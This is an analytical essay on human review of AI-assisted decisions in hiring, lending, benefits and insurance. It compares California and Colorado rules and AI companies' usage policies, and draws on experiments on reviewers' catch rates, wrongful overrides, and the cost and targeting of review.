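The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions cover technology that processes personal information to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person understands the output, considers other relevant information and can change the result. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, but the agency dropped that wording. The rules took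 effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

Colorado's SB 26-189 covers technology that materially influences a consequential decision, even if a person reviews the output. The statute takes effect on the same day unless x.AI's lawsuit delays it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties.

The recruiter who read 40 applications worked for an employer that used the ranking to turn down the other 560 applicants without anyone opening their files. California's rules and Colorado's statute would both cover those rejections. If she had instead opened all 600 files with the scores on display, understood what the scores meant and felt free to ignore them, California's rules would not have applied. Colorado's statute still would have if the scores had changed whom she invited.

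California therefore gives employers a reason to pay for real human involvement, since it exempts them from the other duties. That exemption is reasonable if reviewers correct bad rankings rather than mostly following them. Colorado has no such exemption, but somebody has to establish that the output changed the decision.

An employer could test whether scores influence its recruiters by taking 200 applicants with low scores and hiding the scores of a random half. If recruiters invite ten of the 100 applicants whose scores are hidden and only two of the 100 whose scores they can see, the scores are influencing them. Few employers will volunteer for a test whose result could bring them under the statute, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

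California's employment discrimination regulations, in force since October 2025, use a broader test than its privacy rules and cover automated systems that make a decision or facilitate a human one. The same ranking tool can therefore fall outside the privacy rules because a recruiter is involved but still come under the discrimination rules.

### Where AI companies draw the line

Companies that sell language models also restrict how customers use them in decisions about people. These restrictions are contract terms, and the usual penalty for breaking them is losing access to the model. A rejected applicant is not a party to the contract, but the terms still matter because they apply in places with no AI law and to uses that legislators have not listed.

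The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* effective from 12 November 2026 sets requirements for recommendations in 11 high-risk areas, including credit, insurance, housing, employment and public benefits. In employment, it covers screening and ranking applicants as well as hiring and rejecting them. A qualified person must meaningfully review each recommendation before anyone acts on it and remains responsible for the outcome. The policy waives the review for some wholly favourable decisions. The customer must also tell the person concerned that it used AI. An employer that used Claude to rank 600 lawyers and opened only 40 of their files would break these terms, because nobody would have reviewed the recommendation to reject the other 560.

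The requirements don't apply to work that is related to a high-risk recommendation but doesn't provide one. Anthropic's examples include internal drafting, research, summarisation and analysis, as long as the result isn't the final recommendation. They also include applying a fixed rule where the model exercises no judgement about the individual. A housing office could rely on that exclusion to have Claude compare each household's income with a limit. If the rule simply added up every payment, the office could refuse the household with the back wages without any review. The exclusion would no longer apply if Claude had to work out whether the back wages counted as regular income, because it would then be exercising judgement.

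OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, prohibit customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment, housing, insurance, credit and essential government services. A version from November 2025 referred to high-stakes "decisions" instead. The new wording covers decisions, transactions, submissions and any other step that materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests.

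The change matters for AI agents, which can harm someone without deciding anything in the usual sense. An agent that tidies up a benefits office's records might withdraw applications that have been incomplete for 30 days. Before the change, its operator could have said the agent made no decision because it never assessed anyone's eligibility. But withdrawing an application is an action, and the applicant loses her place in the queue or the benefit itself. OpenAI doesn't define human review as Anthropic does, so an official who approves a list of 300 withdrawals at once might satisfy OpenAI's wording.

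### The summary that left out the letter

The requirements in Anthropic's policy probably wouldn't cover the summary of the borrower's file, because it is internal and the loan officer makes the decision. If the summary had ended with "does not meet lending criteria", it would have been a recommendation to deny credit, and a qualified person would have had to review it. The policy therefore protects the borrower more from an explicit recommendation, which the officer can see and question, than from an omission he can't see.

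OpenAI's wording looks wider, because a summary could count as a step that materially affects her access to credit, but the policy prohibits only automation without human review. The lender can reply that a loan officer read the summary and made the decision, even though he never saw the letter.

Legislators have set their tests differently, so the same half-page summary can fall inside one set of rules and outside another.

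| Rules | Do they cover the summary? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the draft guidelines | Probably, if the vendor intends the system for assessing borrowers, because it selects facts about one person's creditworthiness |
| California's privacy rules | Yes, if the officer relied on the summary alone; no, if he also considered the other relevant information and could change the result |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Yes, if the omission changed the substance of the decision |
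| Anthropic | Probably not, because it is an internal summary |
| OpenAI | Probably not, because a person reviewed it before refusing the loan |

Some evidence suggests that summaries change how a person's case looks. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, had language models summarise real case notes on 617 people receiving social care in England, once as written and once with the person's gender swapped. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men than for women with the same notes, and tended to play down women's needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference, so an office's choice of model could affect how serious its female clients' needs appear.

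A social worker who read only Gemma's summary of a woman's notes could not have noticed the problem, because it shows only in comparison with the summary of otherwise identical notes about a man. Rickman compared the wording of the summaries, not the care that people received as a result, and newer models may behave differently. To measure the effect on decisions, an experimenter would have to give some officials the full file and others only a summary of it, then compare whom each group refuses.

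Even a low rate of omissions could affect many people. Suppose a lender uses a model to summarise 10,000 applications a year, 5% of the files contain a document that should change a refusal to an approval, and the model leaves out one in five of those documents. If officers read only the summaries, they will wrongly refuse 100 applicants a year. A second officer who checks each refusal against the same summary will agree with all 100, and the lender's records will show that both officers followed its policy.

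It would help if the model linked every statement in its summary to a page and listed the documents it hadn't used, so that an officer would at least see that a letter from the bank existed. The lender could also require him to read the original documents before refusing anyone. He would then use the summary as a guide to the file and make the decision himself. But if reading a file takes 20 minutes and the lender refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 applicants each year, officers would spend 1,000 hours a year on this reading, time the lender probably bought the software to save.

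## Whether human reviewers correct wrong decisions

A lender that requires its officers to read the original file before refusing anyone depends on them to notice the software's mistakes. California's privacy rules, Colorado's statute and the AI companies' usage policies depend on reviewers in the same way. Researchers have tested how well recruiters, bankers, benefits caseworkers and doctors do this job. In experiments, most reviewers let through most of the wrong outputs, though some professionals working from full files in their own jobs have done better.

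### Two rates for one reviewer

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer corrects, and the wrongful override rate is the share of right outputs that she changes for the worse. A claims handler who overturns every refusal the AI recommends has a catch rate of 100% on wrong refusals, but she also pays the fraudulent claims that the AI was right to refuse. If she accepts every AI recommendation instead, both rates are zero.

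Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewer has a catch rate of 60% and a wrongful override rate of 5%. She corrects 60 of the wrong recommendations but wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 right ones, so the number of errors falls only from 100 to 85. The vendor then improves the software so that only 20 in 1,000 are wrong. With the same rates, she now corrects 12 recommendations and wrongly overrides 49, so her review raises the number of errors from 20 to 57. An employer that knew only her catch rate, which is still 60%, would think she was as useful as before.

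Most organisations know neither rate. Their records show only how often reviewers change an output. If a reviewer changes 30 of 1,000 recommendations, all 30 changes could be corrections or all 30 could be mistakes. Telling corrections from mistakes requires knowing the right answers, so experimenters usually set tasks with answers that experts have already checked.

### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

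Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Each participant saw a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally well qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable and was included to identify participants who weren't paying attention. Participants did one round without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations, which ranged from showing no racial preference to recommending only applicants from one racial group.

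In *No Thoughts Just AI*, participants filling high-status jobs without AI chose more white than non-white applicants about half the time. They did so 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white applicants, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-white applicants. When the AI had a milder bias, copied from the preferences of real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as low quality shifted strongly towards non-white applicants for high-status jobs when it recommended only them.

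These participants were members of the public, and a recruiter who has to work with the people she hires might take more care. The study also can't measure how often reviewers catch wrong decisions, because the four applicants were equally good and no single choice was wrong. But bias often reaches a reviewer this way, as a series of choices that each look reasonable. She can defend every pick, and she can't tell from five résumés that the software favors white applicants across thousands of jobs.

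Professionals followed the software much less in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany in 2023 and asked them to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers or decided how much of a small loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose good performers. One group had no AI, another had a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and a third had a "fair" model that used neither. The models were random forests, a conventional method of prediction, so the results may not carry over to language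 models that give reasons for their answers.

The professionals chose the applicant the AI graded higher only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two steps apart. Most would have earned significantly more by always following its recommendations. They followed the fair model no more often than the biased, generic one, although the instructions had told them which one they were using. Without AI recommendations, they slightly favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, and the generic model turned it into a preference for men.

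Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals' low compliance supports that conclusion. Yet the generic model's grades still changed who got the job or the loan, so the professionals ignored much of its useful advice while adopting some of its bias. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

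### Caseworkers and doctors with language models

The clearest figures on public benefits come from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps. The caseworkers answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules, such as whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the experimenters fixed the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were right.

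On the 35 questions where at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone were right 38% of the time. Those who saw a wrong suggestion were right 18.5% of the time (the catch rate), and those who saw a right one were right 73% of the time (a wrongful override rate of 27%). On the easiest of these questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers must have given up a right answer they would have found alone. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy.

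More than a third of the caseworkers failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the results because real caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention. Keeping them seems right for estimating what happens in an office, though caseworkers may try harder with a real client.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They could then revise their responses after seeing the answer and cited sources from CORA, a system that searches medical texts before a language model answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

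The same experiment can also be read with CORA as the decision-maker and the physician as its reviewer. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers, a catch rate of 34%, but gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases it got right, a wrongful override rate of 10%. CORA made the physicians more accurate, but their final answers were still less accurate than CORA's.

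An older experiment suggests that experience helps reviewers correct wrong suggestions. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20% of the time and the most experienced 46% of the time.

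| Reviewers | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits caseworkers (Gosciak and colleagues) | 18.5% | 27% |
| Physicians in dermatology (Chanda and colleagues) | 34% | 10% |
| Least experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 20% | 20% |
| Most experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 46% | 18% |

The table can't be used to rank the professions because their tasks differed too much. But even the best group missed more than half of the wrong outputs, and every group also changed some correct ones.

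### Professionals in their own jobs

Results from field studies are more favourable. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in the admissions process of a selective American university. Two models of similar accuracy scored each of 19,545 applicants from one to ten, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. If the officers had relied on the scores, applicants whose higher score was shown should have been admitted more often than those whose lower score was shown.

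Showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The score could still have mattered, because only about 4% of these applicants got in and the margin of error includes an effect of one percentage point. An effect that large would mean that being randomly assigned the higher score improved an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Every officer also saw some score, so the experiment can't show what they would have done without one.

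Lee and colleagues describe other field studies with mixed results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate used a risk score along with their own judgement. The gap between the shares of Black and white children they selected was 9%, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. In another study, child welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow a score when it had been miscalculated, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But when Kentucky introduced recommended bail conditions based on risk scores, judges overrode the recommendations to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. An employer or lender therefore needs to count wrongful overrides separately for each group, as it would count a model's errors.

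The successful reviewers had other information to compare with the score. Hotline staff can draw on the caller's account, and the admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters that the models had not fully used. The university also never advanced or rejected anyone because of a score. A claims handler who sees a fraud flag and a half-page summary is more like the caseworkers with their short client cards.

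### Why reviewers miss errors

People who see a number first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A loan officer may see two missed payments as a pattern if the file is marked "82% risk of default", but as a slip if it is marked 15%. Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran experiments on risk scores before language models were in common use. As Lee and colleagues summarise them, the scores changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with everything else they were supposed to consider. So a judge who has to balance the chance of reoffending against a defendant's liberty might become harsher even if the score made her forecast more accurate.

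Reviewers also miss problems the software doesn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these errors of omission, as distinct from errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. The loan officer who never learned of the bank's letter made an error of omission because he had no independent information. Even when reviewers can check the software's output, doing so can be laborious. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

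Reviewing becomes duller as the software improves. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer reads 49 correct ones for every mistake and learns on most days that signing is safe. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an experiment on recruiters that found signs of people "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, and with higher-quality AI they performed worse than inexperienced colleagues. So the share of mistakes that reviewers caught when the software was poor may not hold once the vendor improves it.

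Vigilance would matter less if reviewers learned from their mistakes, but someone has to point those mistakes out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model that tried to persuade them of an answer. The model had always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time.

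Five conversations provide little experience, but more time doesn't help if reviewers never find out whether their decisions were right. A recruiter gets no such feedback about the people she rejects. A claims handler could learn from appeals if her employer sent her the results, but she would still hear nothing about claimants who gave up.

Disagreeing is also harder for the reviewer than agreeing, as it is for the Nevada referee who rejects the AI's draft. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. A reviewer has good reason to approve the software's decision if she is unsure what would justify an override and knows that her manager chose the software.

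### 400 files in a day

Suppose a manager expects a reviewer to clear 400 files in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each file, or 63 if she takes an hour for lunch and breaks.

The caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds to answer a multiple-choice question about one client, with no documents to open. The résumé screeners had 48 seconds for each résumé. A reviewer with 72 seconds therefore has time for roughly the kind of review that performed badly in those experiments, but not for one that includes reading the letter on page 23.

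An override takes even longer. If each one requires a ten-minute memo, it takes the time of more than eight files. A reviewer who writes ten memos has 6 hours and 20 minutes left for the other 390 files, or 58 seconds each, so taking more care over a few people means giving the rest less attention.

Hurry also affects how reviewers think about the files they do open. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and traced over-reliance on automation to limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) concludes from their analysis that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. Any description of human review therefore needs to include the time available for each file, because an organisation can truthfully tell a regulator that a trained person with full authority examines every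 refusal without mentioning that she examines 400 a day.

### Changes to the reviewer's task

The best-supported change is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, since she can't anchor on a score she hasn't seen. Yet the physicians using CORA all answered first, and when they were right and CORA was wrong, they still switched to its answer or another wrong one in 17 of 48 cases. Answering first also requires the reviewer to do the whole assessment herself, which she can't do in 72 seconds.

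Explanations have a poor record of helping reviewers catch wrong recommendations. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that they can make people accept right and wrong recommendations alike without making the human and the machine more accurate together. They help when checking a recommendation is easier than doing the task alone. If a fraud tool displays two receipts with the same serial number, a claims handler can confirm the problem in seconds, but a list of factors that raised the score, such as "claim history" and "region", gives her nothing to check.

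Citations give the reviewer a page to check, but they may also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, when a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and some physicians may have judged a source supportive because CORA had already persuaded them. Still, a citation shows only that a page exists and looks relevant. Adding citations to the loan summary would not point the reviewer to a letter that the summary left out.

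*Is That Clear?* reports that asking people questions that make them reason about an answer has improved their ability to spot flawed claims, but that people tend to give lower ratings to interventions that make them deliberate. A vendor that chooses its review screen by user satisfaction may therefore choose a version with which reviewers catch fewer errors.

Raising awareness of bias looks weaker. Some participants in *No Thoughts Just AI* took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening résumés. They selected applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The EU's AI Act requires vendors to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may achieve little, as suggested by the participants who followed recommendations they thought were bad.

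Feedback worked in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and an organisation can create it with seeded test cases, which are files with a known error that a supervisor mixes in with the real ones. Airport security agencies similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. An insurer could add five such files to each day's 400. After 20 working days the reviewer has seen 100 of them, and if she caught 40, her catch rate is about 40%, give or take ten percentage points. The supervisor can tell her about each miss the same day. Adding files where experts have confirmed that the AI is right would also measure how often she wrongly overrides it.

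None of the experiments described here tested seeded files in an office, and seeded files could fail in obvious ways. Reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, or a manager may use the scores to punish people whose real problem is the workload. But seeded files would give an organisation evidence about its own reviewers, which it otherwise lacks. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for testing overseers because people in its writers' experiment did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

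The case for selective referral, in which the software sends only doubtful cases to a person, rests more on reasoning than on evidence. If the insurer's reviewer handled only the 40 least certain files of the 400, she could spend 12 minutes on each. That works if the errors are among those 40, but the software may assign high confidence to a misread handwritten receipt, and then nobody reviews the file. The insurer can check for such errors by sending her a few random files from the other 360 each day.

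Protected time is also untested. The example of the ten insurers assumed that longer reviews catch more errors, but no experiment described here varied review time to test this. More time should help a reviewer who has documents to check, but it would do little for one who has only a score. Looking at a wrong suggestion for longer presumably would not have taught the caseworkers the rule.

### Who should look for which errors

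A reviewer cannot see some errors, however well the organisation designs her task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, developers or analysts look at many cases together and retrain the model or change the work around it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces the law and the organisation's contracts.

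In the recruiting example, a recruiter could notice that the software had dropped one lawyer's work history. An analyst comparing recommendations by race over six months could find a preference for white applicants. A compliance officer could suspend the tool if nobody corrected that preference. If the recruiter had to do all three jobs, she would be answerable for a pattern she can't see.

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. Their framework groups the conditions for success into human factors such as knowledge and motivation, technical factors such as warnings and displays of uncertainty, and organisational factors such as time and clear responsibilities. The framework is a proposal from a seminar of researchers in several disciplines, and they offer no experiment showing that organisations that adopt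 it catch more errors. Its most useful idea may be to judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, since having a reviewer doesn't establish that it does.

The framework also separates three things a reviewer might achieve: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so that the two together outperform either alone. The physicians working with CORA detected some errors but did not achieve the third, because CORA alone did better than the two together.

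### What California and Colorado require of a reviewer

Colorado's statute requires more of a reviewer than California's three conditions of understanding, other information and authority. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2026), the reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence rather than default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose and limits and the main factors behind its output.

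The statute requires the state's attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. Under a draft published on 11 August 2026, the reviewer would, whenever feasible, have to be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did. The reviewer could not use automated decision-making technology in the review, and the employer would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation and from pressure by senior managers. The employer would have to confirm a request within ten days and answer it within 45, with reasons specific to the person's evidence. Where possible, the refusal would not take effect in the meantime.

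| Known failure | California's privacy rules | Colorado's statute | Colorado's draft rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the output | Not addressed | Reviewer must not default to it | Independent reviewer who uses no automated tool |
| Attention falls when errors are rare | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Too little time | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum, but the employer must keep timestamps |
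| No independent information | Reviewer must consider other relevant information | Reviewer must consider primary evidence | Reasons must refer to the evidence |
| Disagreeing is costly | Reviewer must be able to change the result | Reviewer must have authority to override | Protection from pressure and retaliation |
| No feedback | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Both states deal best with missing information. A Colorado reviewer, for example, would have to look for the letter from the bank. Both also require that the reviewer have authority to override the decision. That authority doesn't help much if using it takes her ten minutes and an awkward conversation, and only Colorado's draft addresses the conversation.

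The advice not to default to the output is sound, but a reviewer may be unable to follow it. She can sincerely believe that she weighed a score independently even though it shifted her judgment. The draft rules would bar her from using the tool, but they also require that she can find out which factors produced its output, and she knows that it contributed to a refusal. Reading the evidence and writing down a provisional view before seeing the output would reduce this influence, but Duane Morris mentions no such requirement.

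The two states also put the reviewer at different points. California's test concerns the person who makes the original decision, who sees every file and few errors. Colorado's reviewer sees only adverse decisions that have been challenged. Suppose an employer refuses 10,000 applicants and 200 of the refusals are wrong. If half of the wrongly refused applicants and 5% of the others ask for a review, the reviewer receives 590 requests, of which 100 concern real errors. About one in six of the refusals under review is then wrong, compared with one in 50 of all refusals, which should keep the reviewer alert. The other 100 wrongly refused applicants never ask for a review, so their refusals are not corrected.

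Under the draft, the employer would have to prove that a review was not commercially reasonable. The factors include the harm, whether it can be reversed, the size of the employer and the cost of the review. For a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the rules would presume that a review is reasonable. The employer would also have to record who reviewed the case, when, what evidence the reviewer had and whether they changed the result.

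A regulator could learn from those records that a reviewer had cleared 400 files in a day, but not how many she got wrong. In both states, a company could give a trained, independent and well-informed reviewer full authority over its decisions and never find out whether she catches 20% of the errors or 80%.

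## When review is worth its cost, and whether only refusals need it

An insurer that doesn't know whether its reviewer catches 20% or 80% of the AI's errors can't tell whether her review is worth paying for. Her corrections spare some claimants a wrongful refusal, but she also changes some correct outputs, and her hours cost money. The insurer can work out whether review does more good than harm by adding up these effects for an average file.

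### The value of reviewing one file

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends that organisations record whether a reviewer corrects a machine's error, accepts it, changes a correct output unnecessarily, or refers an unclear case to someone else. Leaving referrals aside, only a correction or an unnecessary change affects the decision.

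Suppose an insurer's AI recommends refusing claims, and a share *e* of those recommendations are wrong. The reviewer corrects a wrong one with probability *d*, her catch rate, which spares the claimant a harm *H*. She overturns a right one with probability *w*, her wrongful override rate, and the insurer then loses *L* by paying a claim it doesn't owe. Each review costs *k*. The average value of a review is therefore:

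*e* × *d* × *H* − (1 − *e*) × *w* × *L* − *k*

Suppose, for illustration, that *e* is 8%, *H* is $5,000, *w* is 2%, *L* is $2,000 and *k* is $25. If the reviewer catches 40% of errors, corrections are worth $160 per file, wrongful overrides cost about $37 and the review costs $25, for a net gain of about $98. If the reviewer catches 10%, corrections are worth $40 and each review loses about $22. The reviewer has to catch about 15% of errors to break even. With a wrongful override rate of 27%, like that of the Los Angeles caseworkers, review would be harmful here even if the reviewer caught every error.

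Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, give a simpler test that considers accuracy alone. Review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers are right more often than the AI on the files they review. They tested this with simulated reviewers and software that predicts when a river is too warm for salmon. Review began to help when reviewer accuracy reached somewhere between 90% and 95%, close to the 93% they had predicted. Many real reviewers would fail such a test. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

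### What happens as the AI improves

If the reviewer's two rates stay the same, review quickly loses its value as the AI improves.

| AI's error rate | Gain from corrections | Loss from wrongful overrides | Cost of review | Value per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $160 | $37 | $25 | +$98 |
| 4% | $80 | $38 | $25 | +$17 |
| 2% | $40 | $39 | $25 | −$24 |
| 1% | $20 | $40 | $25 | −$45 |

Review is worth its cost only when the error rate is above about 3.2%. Below about 2%, it would do harm even if it were free. The real threshold is probably higher, because reviewers are less attentive when errors are rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical result. If people treat the AI's information as independent of their own when the two overlap, they will do worse with a good enough AI than it would do alone, although people who combined the information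 perfectly would always add something.

An insurer that wants to stop reviewing can learn the AI's error rate only by checking files. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies a standard statistical rule to this problem. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 3.2%, the insurer needs 93 randomly chosen files in a row without an error. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time would pass that test only about one time in seven, so the insurer would need a larger sample that allows for a few errors.

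Overestimating an AI's accuracy is expensive. An insurer that believes its AI's error rate is 0.8% when it is 8% will calculate that each review loses $49, and will abandon reviews that gain $98. Lijo tested the effect of such a belief on an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When told that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. The experiment did not include human reviewers, who might have been more or less suspicious.

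In Lijo's mathematical model, a worker who checks for exactly as long as checking is worthwhile lets through the same number of errors per 1,000 files even as the AI improves, until the AI is good enough to use without review. So an insurer that shortens its reviews with every upgrade may save hours without reducing the number of people it wrongly refuses.

### When someone else bears the harm

The formula includes the claimant's losses as well as the insurer's, but the insurer may count only its own. If it compensates only one wrongly refused claimant in ten, as in the example of the ten insurers, a correction is worth $500 to it on average instead of $5,000. The insurer then loses an average of $46 on each review, so it will drop reviews that are worth $98 to the insurer and claimants combined. Economists call the ignored harm an externality. Liability can make the insurer count that harm,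 but according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, only if someone can use records to trace it to whoever caused it.

The American food stamp programme, SNAP, shows that whether review is worth its cost to an organisation can depend on which harms the organisation pays for. The states decide who qualifies, but the federal government has always paid for the benefits. Under a 2025 budget law, states with high payment error rates must pay up to 15% of the benefits, generally from October 2027, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control*. The charge starts at an error rate of 6%. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated reviews that correct mistakes before benefits go out, and found that getting below 6% would generally cost a state much less than even the smallest charge.

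But the payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits. *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), from APHSA, the association of state agencies, lists application denials among the things the rate does not measure. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) points out that a state that refused everyone would have an error rate of zero. A separate federal measure covers refusals. A state that does worse than average on it must produce an improvement plan but doesn't have to pay towards benefits. States therefore have a much stronger financial reason to check payments than to check refusals.

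Those refusals are often wrong. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that 17% of denials, terminations and suspensions in the 2023 fiscal year were the wrong action. The headline error rate was higher, at 44.5%, because it also counts unclear notices, missed deadlines and other procedural faults. FRAC treats the headline rate as the share of eligible people wrongly refused or cut off, which greatly overstates the problem.

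### Which files to review

Suppose the insurer's AI refuses 10,000 claims, of which 800 are valid, and 500 of those 800 errors are among the 2,000 refusals the AI was least certain about. As before, the reviewer has a catch rate of 40% and a wrongful override rate of 2%.

| Scheme | Files reviewed | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals left standing | Right refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
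| Every refusal | 10,000 | 320 | 480 | 184 |
| A random tenth | 1,000 | 32 | 768 | 18 |
| The least certain fifth | 2,000 | 200 | 600 | 30 |
| Appeals only | 80, plus appeals by people correctly refused | 64 | 736 | Depends on who else appeals |

Appeals leave most errors uncorrected in this example, although they look efficient because the claimant often knows exactly what went wrong. Of the 800 people wrongly refused, 10% appeal and 80% of those win, which corrects 64 errors and leaves 736. The appeals officer is twice as likely as the reviewer to correct an error she sees, but she sees only one in ten. Half of the wrongly refused people would have to appeal for her to correct as many errors as the reviewer who reads everything. Successful appeals are also a poor measure of the AI's accuracy. A manager who counts them will find 64 errors in 10,000 refusals and may conclude that the error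 rate is 0.64%, when it is 8%.

Reviewing a random tenth corrects even fewer errors, but it gives the insurer a representative sample of all its refusals, including those nobody disputes. SNAP relies on this method. Together, states review about 50,000 cases a year, interviewing households and checking their circumstances against other sources, and the federal government re-reviews about half of them.

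Limited review time is best used on the files the AI is least certain about, if its confidence is a good guide to its mistakes. On the earlier figures, reviewing the least certain fifth is worth $890,000 and reviewing everything is worth $982,000, so the remaining 8,000 files add only about $11.50 each. Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, an organisation that starts with the files where review is worth most gains less from each file it adds.

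But if the AI's confidence has nothing to do with its mistakes, the least certain fifth will contain only 160 errors, and the reviewer will correct 64 of them, no more than appeals would. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that for groups on which a model is less accurate, it can even be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Claimants with handwritten receipts might then get more wrong refusals and fewer reviews. In other cases, the AI is uncertain mainly about people from under-represented groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that some people then receive decisions made with the AI's help while others receive decisions from a person working alone.

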